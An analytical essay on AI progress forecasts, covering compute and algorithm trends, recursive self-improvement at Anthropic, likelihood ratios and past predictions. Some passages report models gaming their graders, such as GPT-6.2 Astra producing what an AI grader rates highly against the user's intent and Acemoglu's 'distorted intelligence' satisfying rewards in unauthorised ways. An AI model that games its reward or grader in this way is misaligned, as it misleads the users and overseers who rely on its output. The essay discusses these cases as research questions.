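Epoch points out that these three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have tried hard to improve and answers are easy to check. The study had no comparable measure of other abilities, so it can't show that they didn't speed up, though people often read it that way. Progress in writing, for example, may have accelerated unnoticed.

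Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure in Epoch's study, WeirdML, which asks models to write working code in five attempts without external tools. A program can check these answers as easily as those of other coding tests, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. If so, the faster progress in ordinary programming didn't carry over even to a slightly unusual kind, which favours the many-skills view. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

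Results from OpenAI also don't fit the simple explanation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents did far worse at writing code to run finished models than at watching training runs for problems. Yet the code is easy to check, since it either works or doesn't, and watching training runs seems to call for more judgment. Difficulty and the amount of practice matter as well as ease of checking.

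### Does the skill carry over?

The cleanest way to test whether practice at mathematics and programming improves judgment would be to train one of two identical copies of a model on checkable tasks alone, then compare the copies on work that only experts can assess. The 2026 results on judgment instead compare finished models, which differ in size, data and many kinds of training. They can show whether judgment is improving but not whether that practice is the cause.

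Models' judgment is improving in some areas. Their research designs in political science went from far worse than Snyder's to better, even though no program can grade them. The standards for a good design are fairly explicit. A reader can ask whether the study compares like with like and whether something else could have caused the result, and a model that has learned to look for gaps in a proof might well do the same with a research design. This is the best evidence for transfer among these results, but it also suggests a limit to transfer, because choosing a question has no such list of faults to look for.

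Choosing experiments seems to be on the favourable side of that limit. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This seems to contradict TASTE's finding about research judgment, but nobody ran the proposals in TASTE, whereas in TasteVal an experiment soon shows whether the idea behind it was good. "Research taste" evidently covers at least two skills, and models have become good at the one with quick feedback.

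Companies could also train judgment directly instead of relying on transfer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses large-scale signals from the scientific community as the score in reinforcement learning, and reports that models learned to judge and propose ideas with higher impact. Such a score rewards what scientists notice and approve of, which is related to good research but not the same, so a model trained hard enough on it might learn to propose fashionable ideas. Mowshowitz sees something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thinks is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when it doesn't match the user's intent. If he is right, more practice with imperfect scores can make a model's judgment worse.

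Step 3 therefore holds for well-defined problems, where the gains cover too many subjects for current models to be reasonably called narrow in the way a chess engine is. It hasn't been established for deciding which problems are worth solving, or for much of the work in which success depends on other people's wishes. Even if every skill needed its own practice, companies could cover a great many jobs by building that practice one job at a time. Superhuman ability in the rest would require either transfer from other skills or a trustworthy way to score judgment. METR's improving marks for test design suggest that either could come sooner, while the flat results on TASTE suggest a longer wait. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters probably won't have a chart for judgment like the one for software.

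## What drives the progress and what could stop it

Step 4 of the inference requires capability to keep growing, so the causes of that growth have to last. AI companies have been using more computing power, finding better algorithms and doing more reinforcement learning. They can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the others, so one of these causes can run out some time before growth in capability slows.

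### Chips and the money to buy them

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Mantell and Stewart mention signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

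Companies train and run models on all the chips they own, old and new. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of these chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports more recent growth of 2.6-fold in a year. Total capacity responds slowly to changes in sales. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then levelled off, and no chips wore out, capacity would still rise by 60% in the next year and by 38% in the year after. A slump in chip sales would therefore slow AI down over several years rather than halt it.

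Revenue is growing faster than the supply of chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. Chips are probably a tighter limit than money at the moment, and customers compete with researchers for those chips.

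That will change if the growth continues long enough. Revenue of $100 billion growing eightfold a year would exceed world economic output within four years. Spending can't keep growing at its current rate indefinitely either. Assuming a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, companies that want 2.5 times as much power each year have to spend 1.8 times as much each year, which is ten times as much after four years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the rapid scale-up can last only a few more years, because continuing it after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

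### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If the computing power used in the largest training runs also grew 2.5-fold a year, the combined effect would equal 15-fold yearly growth in computing power with the old algorithms. Better algorithms would account for about two thirds of the doublings in that growth.

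In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes even more of the progress to algorithms, writing that they have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high. Anyone who overestimates the computing power used to train the newest models will also underestimate how much algorithms contributed.

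If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, after a delay, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve. Five more years of sixfold annual improvement would cut the computing power needed for today's abilities by a factor of nearly 8,000, but there is no agreed estimate of the minimum required. Pretraining has not stalled. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss, the average penalty for wrong guesses about the next word, for models going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures, and pretraining loss has fallen over time at both companies.

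### More reinforcement learning

Companies could at first expand reinforcement learning with little extra computing power because they had done so little of it. If it takes 1% of the computing power used for training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* therefore estimated in early 2026 that this source of fast growth would probably last little more than another year.

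The slowdown the post predicted had not appeared in METR's 50% time horizons by November. One reader thought it was already visible in the 80% horizons, which had risen quickly while reinforcement learning expanded and then seemed to return to their old slope after o3. Only a few models had come out since then, so this was weak evidence. Even if progress slows, the earlier gains will remain. By the post's calculation, two years at the faster pace would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

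Reinforcement learning also takes more computing power on longer tasks. An attempt at a 40-hour task might use 40 times as much as an attempt at a one-hour task, yet each can end in a single pass or fail. Companies can score intermediate steps instead, if someone can define what makes a step good.

The philosopher Toby Ord has instead suggested that the recent gains came mainly from letting models run longer on each problem. *METR Time Horizons*, which relays his suggestion, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagrees. If Ord is right, progress should slow when longer runs become too expensive. Run times have more room to grow than the chip figures suggest, because newer chips are especially good at running models. Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

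### Do LLMs have a ceiling?

All these inputs could keep growing and still fail to produce AGI if something about LLMs prevents it. Sceptics have proposed several such obstacles.

LLMs need far more data than people do. This would already disqualify them under Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million by the age of 20, so Llama 3 trained on roughly 50,000 times as many.

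In 2026 models became quick learners within a single task. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people. It could do so only after vast training, so the objection that training is inefficient still stands. But people also show that much more efficient learning is possible, which counts against a permanent ceiling. A person or an AI might find out how it works.

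A related objection is that models don't keep learning on the job. In June 2025, Patel gave this as his main reason for doubting short timelines. He compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil try once, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next one. Models can now keep notes and reread long records of their work, which helps, but Patel still listed the weakness in November 2026. He had changed his forecast anyway, because he expects AI to help fix it.

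The objection that LLMs depend on checkable rewards has the clearest track record, because Thane Ruthenis attached predictions to it in March 2025. In *A Bear Case*, he argued that reinforcement learning would make LLMs reliable tools for particular tasks, but that the gains would not carry over to work that is hard to check.

| Ruthenis's expectation, March 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
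|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-6 bring subtle improvements, nothing paradigm-shifting | GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations |
| Longer reasoning probably doesn't lead to mathematics being solved | OpenAI's models solved Navier–Stokes, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Software agents break down once a codebase is complex enough | Claude moved Bun's 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising |
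| Reinforcement learning doesn't generalise much beyond easily checked work | Mixed: better research designs in political science, no progress on TASTE |
| In the 2030s LLMs are useful tools, with no "autonomous 10x engineers" | Too early to say |

Ruthenis said he didn't know what would follow if models solved mathematics, and that it might invalidate his other predictions. Models haven't solved mathematics, but they have gone much further than he expected. His doubt about work that is hard to check has held up better than his other predictions.

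Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that LLMs imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act. That describes pretraining well but later training less well, because a proof checker rewards any valid proof, whether or not a person would have written it, and nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Sutton's objection still applies when the reward is human approval.

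The usual reply to such lists of obstacles is that researchers have overcome obstacles before. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the field is good at this, including by inventing new designs. But past success doesn't guarantee future success. If three obstacles remain, and each independently has an 80% chance of being overcome within five years, the chance of overcoming all three in that time is only about 51%.

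In a stronger rejoinder, Ruthenis argues that the constant need for new aids and training methods is evidence that LLMs have no general ability, because if they had it, even the crude agents of early 2023 would have revealed it. This suspicion was reasonable while the new methods achieved little, but it is less convincing now that they have produced models that can do what the 2023 models could not. The 2026 results give less reason for confidence about learning on the job than about any other obstacle.

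### When AI does the research

AI can also speed up its own progress by helping to find better algorithms, which is called recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that different definitions of the term have caused a lot of confusion. The term can mean any help that AI gives to AI research, which plainly exists, or only help strong enough to keep progress accelerating, which is disputed.

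A simple model separates the two. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

If *r* = 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the total research to double efficiency once. After that doubling there are twice as many of them, but they have four times as much to do, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If *r* = 2, they need only 1.41 times the total research for each doubling. Twice as many researchers finish that in 0.71 of the time. In general each doubling takes

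2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 15 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point as good ideas ran out. The acceleration might last for two doublings or for twenty. Even with *r* below 1, progress continues because companies can still buy more chips.

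The real loop includes more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds progress in other fields of research, which can feed back into AI, and economic growth, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it doesn't predict when that will happen and is compatible with Naam's estimate that today's loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

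### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

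The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

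A single jump could also look like acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone would fit one large step when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The unreleased models continued at the faster pace, which makes a lasting change more likely. Claude Fable 5.2, released after the assessment, scored 174 on Epoch's own index, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Mantell and Stewart caution that this is one data point.

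Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part at first. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

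Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

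Anthropic's public numbers understated its progress, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and treated a higher true figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

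Some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely. METR's best judgment is a doubling, but the published data alone are also consistent with a much smaller increase.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, without having seen the redacted evidence.

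Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, any speedup has to come from algorithms. At the growth rates above, sixfold a year for algorithms and 2.5-fold for compute, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the doubling itself is uncertain.

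Finding algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with the same experiments, *n* times as much labour brings √*n* times as much progress. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times the labour. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

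In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since developers had badly misjudged their own speed-up in 2025. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely, and said that believing in one would radically shorten its author's timelines. Cotra's figure, from only seven months later, is two and a half times as high, so either AI's help grew very fast or some part of the calculation is wrong.

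### Experiments, chips and judgment

The square root is the most doubtful part, because it determines how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, for example if AI multiplies research labour by 10 but the company runs no more experiments than before. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it properly can take weeks on thousands of chips, however quickly someone writes the code.

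| How well labour replaces experiments | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5.5 times |
| Moderately (Cotra's square root) | 3.2 times |
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.8 times |

In the last case, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the speed. The algorithms then couldn't improve 2.5 times as fast, so AI labour alone couldn't have doubled Anthropic's overall pace. METR's finding therefore counts against a bottleneck that tight, if METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause. But someone with good reason to believe in the bottleneck should suspect that the acceleration is smaller than METR found or has other causes.

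It is unclear from older data whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to the records of four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the first, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of either was of little use without more of the other.

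AI may also ease the limit on computing power by getting more out of each experiment. In October's TasteVal results, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That gain is equivalent to having 2.3 times the computing power for experiments, which by Cotra's square-root relationship would make research about 1.5 times as fast. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, all with quick feedback, and its result may not hold for experiments the size of a full training run.

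The need for human judgment may also remain a bottleneck. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and points out that most benchmarks cover the programming and not the choice of ideas. It also cites a 2025 study in which models predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. This is encouraging for the loop, but those ideas had scores to predict, unlike the safety proposals in TASTE. METR's interviews suggest that speed can partly replace judgment. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

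Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and those ratings may be too generous. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research labour would be 1.35 times as productive, far less than 10 times. Most of Cotra's speed-up would have to come from Claude helping with work that people still lead.

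Other barriers are outside the companies. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement of the models from their effects on society, which depend on adoption and other slow processes. It suggests that better models will probably remove fewer of these barriers than people often assume. The barriers are a good reason to expect slow economic change, but they do little to stop the models from improving.

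The companies could also decide to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that they agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wants such limits too, but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. An effective limit would end the trend for reasons that can't be predicted from past progress.

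### Past the human level

Step 5 is that continued growth will pass human level by a wide margin. There is no obvious reason for growth to stop at human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and works for only a few decades. A data centre has none of these limits. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people.

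Running many copies of a model may still not be enough for superintelligence. Ten thousand average chess players can't beat Stockfish by discussing each move, and a million copies of a decent physicist might all miss the same idea. Superhuman quality has to come from better models, and TasteVal is some evidence that they can reach it. If models' efficiency kept doubling every three months, they passed the best human attempts around mid-2026 and more than doubled that level within four months, without slowing at the best human level.

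Progress could still be slower above human level, because models would have no human answers to learn from. Expert writing can teach a model roughly what experts know, but to go further the model needs another way to find its errors. Mathematics has an ideal one, since a proof checker works equally well on proofs that no person could have found.

Human judges are less suitable as a source of training feedback. If they can rank research plans reliably only up to a certain quality, training improves the plans up to that point and afterwards mostly makes them more impressive to the judges. That point can be well above the quality of the judges' own work, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced, as when mathematicians follow proofs they would never have found. An AI critic that points out flaws might raise the limit further. But it is hard to see how human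 approval alone could lead to answers far beyond what the judges can understand.

In other fields, ideas have to be tested in the real world, which is slow. A trial of a cancer drug takes years, and a smarter researcher can't find out any sooner how long the patients survive. An AI might learn more from each trial than people do, or choose better trials, and simulations may replace some of them, but its progress would still depend partly on how long trials take.

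Some tasks also leave little room to outperform humans. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no intelligence can expect to predict more than half of fair coin tosses. Forecasting may be another such task. The best bots matched professional forecasters in 2026, after trailing far behind a year earlier. A large lead by 2028 would show that people had been missing much that was predictable, while continued parity may be partly due to uncertainty in the events themselves.

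## How far each kind of evidence should move a forecast

Models have proved famous conjectures, but they can't do the work of Epoch AI's staff to an acceptable standard. People who expect superintelligence cite the first fact, and people who doubt it cite the second. To combine the two in one forecast, it helps to compare how probable each fact would have been under each view.

### Likelihood ratios

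Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. A wet pavement in the morning is normally a sign of overnight rain. But if a cleaning lorry hoses the street down every night, the pavement will be wet whether or not it rained, so a wet pavement is no evidence of rain.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

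The odds of A against B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and new evidence multiplies them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If A and B are the only possibilities, odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Many arguments about AI leave out how likely the evidence would be if their conclusion were false. Improvements in AI tools are consistent with both a path to superintelligence and a future in which AI never becomes more than a tool.

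### A worked example

Hypothesis A is that current AI is on a path to superhuman general intelligence within two decades. Hypothesis B is that it levels off as a useful tool. The forecast starts at even odds between them. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody can measure them.

| Observation | Probability if A | Probability if B | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
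| AI tools become somewhat more useful | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.06 to 1 |
| AI solves long-open problems in several fields | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Judgment lags behind other abilities | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 2.9 to 1 |

The final odds of 2.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75% for A.

The first row alone would move the probability only from 50% to 51%, because a technology that ends up as a useful tool also has to become more useful along the way. Even if the probability of improvement under B were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the final probability would rise only to 79%.

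In the second row, A gets only 0.5 because AI on a path to superintelligence could have developed other abilities first. B gets as much as 0.1 because mathematics might be a special case, as chess was. The third row counts against A. If AI levels off as a tool, it presumably stays weak at something important, and judgment is an obvious candidate. The weakness may be temporary if AI keeps improving.

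Most of the disagreement is about the 0.1.

| Chance of solving such problems if AI levels off | Likelihood ratio | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.02 | 25 | 94% |

Someone who thinks proofs are like chess, which has a clear winner and which a machine can practise endlessly, will choose a number near the top of the table. The results in forecasting and research design are reasons to choose a lower number, because no program can check that work immediately.

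Hindsight may have inflated both numbers in that row. A forecaster who started at even odds and used those numbers would have given such breakthroughs a 30% chance in advance, and hardly anyone did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. But the calculation uses only the ratio, so 0.1 and 0.02 would give the same answer as 0.5 and 0.1.

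The two hypotheses also leave out some possibilities, such as superintelligence in 40 years or an international ban on building it, so the 75% is the probability of A given that either A or B is true.

### Counting related evidence once

The breakthroughs in mathematics, computer science and physics share a cause, so treating them as three separate observations overstates the evidence. Once models could prove famous conjectures, success in theoretical computer science was likely whether or not AI was about to level off. If a forecaster gave each breakthrough its own ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 125 and the probability of A would rise to 99%, which is far too high.

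Forecasters should therefore use the probability of the second observation conditional on the first. If that probability was 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, the second observation's likelihood ratio is 1.29. Adding two such observations gives a final probability of 83%.

Sceptics can also count one weakness several times. The flat results on TASTE, Epoch's failure to automate its staff and METR's results on open-ended research all reflect the models' weak judgment. Counting each one separately at 0.56 would bring the probability down to 48%.

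### How past forecasts did

Past forecasts are a check on this kind of reasoning, because they show which way people tend to err.

By early March 2026, Cotra thought her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks too high given METR's November estimate of about 40. Her January forecast had left a 20% chance of a result above roughly 40 hours, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see results that high one time in five. Her January miss is therefore only mild evidence that progress is faster than informed people expect.

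Todd's comparison covers many more forecasters and 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
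| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | no large effect yet (most forecasters) | no large effect yet |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

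These errors aren't independent either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend lasted, and many forecasts were too low for that one reason. The table is still informative, though. It shows that forecasters underestimated what the models could do and how much money they would bring in, but were right that the economy would carry on much as before.

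A well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), erred in the other direction. In its scenario, superhuman AI arrives in 2027. People often quote that year as the whole forecast, but it was only the most likely year, and the median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it places 24 months after publication would come after 32 months.

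The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, largely because its starting estimate was too high, as its authors later concluded. It underestimated revenue growth, putting the leading company's annual rate at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

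Sceptics made their most conspicuous mistake after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the host Rob Wiblin recalls how pessimistic the field was that October. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin was preparing a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, and it came out just as the mood reversed.

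GPT-5 was on the existing trend, so it could not be evidence that the trend had ended, however disappointed people were with it. Public disappointment and excitement both have likelihood ratios close to 1, so neither should move a forecast much. Wiblin notes that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology, and he finds the impressive evidence of 2026 less decisive than it first looks.

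### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most influential alternative to forecasts of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" misleads many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own.

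In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative, but said that people and organisations limit the pace of change more than the models' capabilities do. Their claim is mostly about the speed of social change, and it has held up well. The last row of Todd's table fits this view. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is hardly evidence against it, because AI was about as likely to solve the problem whether companies adopt AI quickly or slowly.

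For the same reason, a disappointing model provides almost no support for the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggested that readers who had adopted this view because of GPT-5 might not have understood the view.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan also defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He adds that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. A discontinuity is less remote than it was in July, since METR has now estimated that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and that AI caused most of the increase. But a doubling isn't obviously a discontinuity, and without a threshold for what counts as one, the two sides could keep arguing about whether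 it has happened.

A forecaster can accept hypothesis A and still expect slow social change. Moll and Imas come close to this view, predicting a continuing explosion in capabilities without double-digit economic growth.

### Wide error bars

In March 2025, a week before joining Anthropic, the researcher Nicholas Carlini argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that people on both sides were too confident. He would not have been surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they saw only ordinary improvement over five years.

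In support of fast progress, he pointed out that some technologies help build their successors, as better computers help engineers design better chips. His example of a plateau was NASA. Its share of the American federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the Moon. Anyone extrapolating that trend in the 1960s would have expected bases on Mars. But the programme's progress had depended on brute-force spending, and its share of the budget then halved and never recovered.

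Carlini still believed something fundamental would stop exponential growth in capability, but had "no earthly idea" what. Physics explains why no tower can reach the Moon, whereas the limits people had proposed for LLMs were only assumptions, and several had already proved wrong. He thought the inability to generate new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier that models might not cross, but the proofs of 2026 are new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

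That should raise his forecast range but leave it wide. His best argument for a plateau concerns money and computing power, and a model that can prove theorems may still be too expensive to improve at the current rate.

### Distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic effect depends on modest assumptions about its abilities. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) records his later, more direct argument about those abilities. He objects to equating intelligence with autonomous, goal-driven behaviour, which plants and insects also show. He defines intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its environment, and argues that AI companies may instead be producing "distorted intelligence", which pursues whatever its training rewarded. Because nobody can specify those rewards completely, the models satisfy them in ways that nobody authorised. He suspects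 that current AI is brittle and will malfunction more as people demand more of it.

There is evidence for distortion, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test of unfamiliar games while experienced users complained that it couldn't work out what they wanted. The prediction of growing malfunction has been less accurate so far, because newer agents succeed more often than older ones at tasks of the same length.

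The economist Joshua Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, as AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. If he is right, misbehaving agents are about equally likely under A and B, so they should move the odds very little.

Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which suggests a more useful test. If he is right, huge gains would be very strong evidence for A, but small gains would be weak evidence about whether AGI is coming, since it may not have arrived yet.

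### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, where several of the people behind *AI 2027* work, publishes the most detailed dated forecasts, and these changed substantially in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

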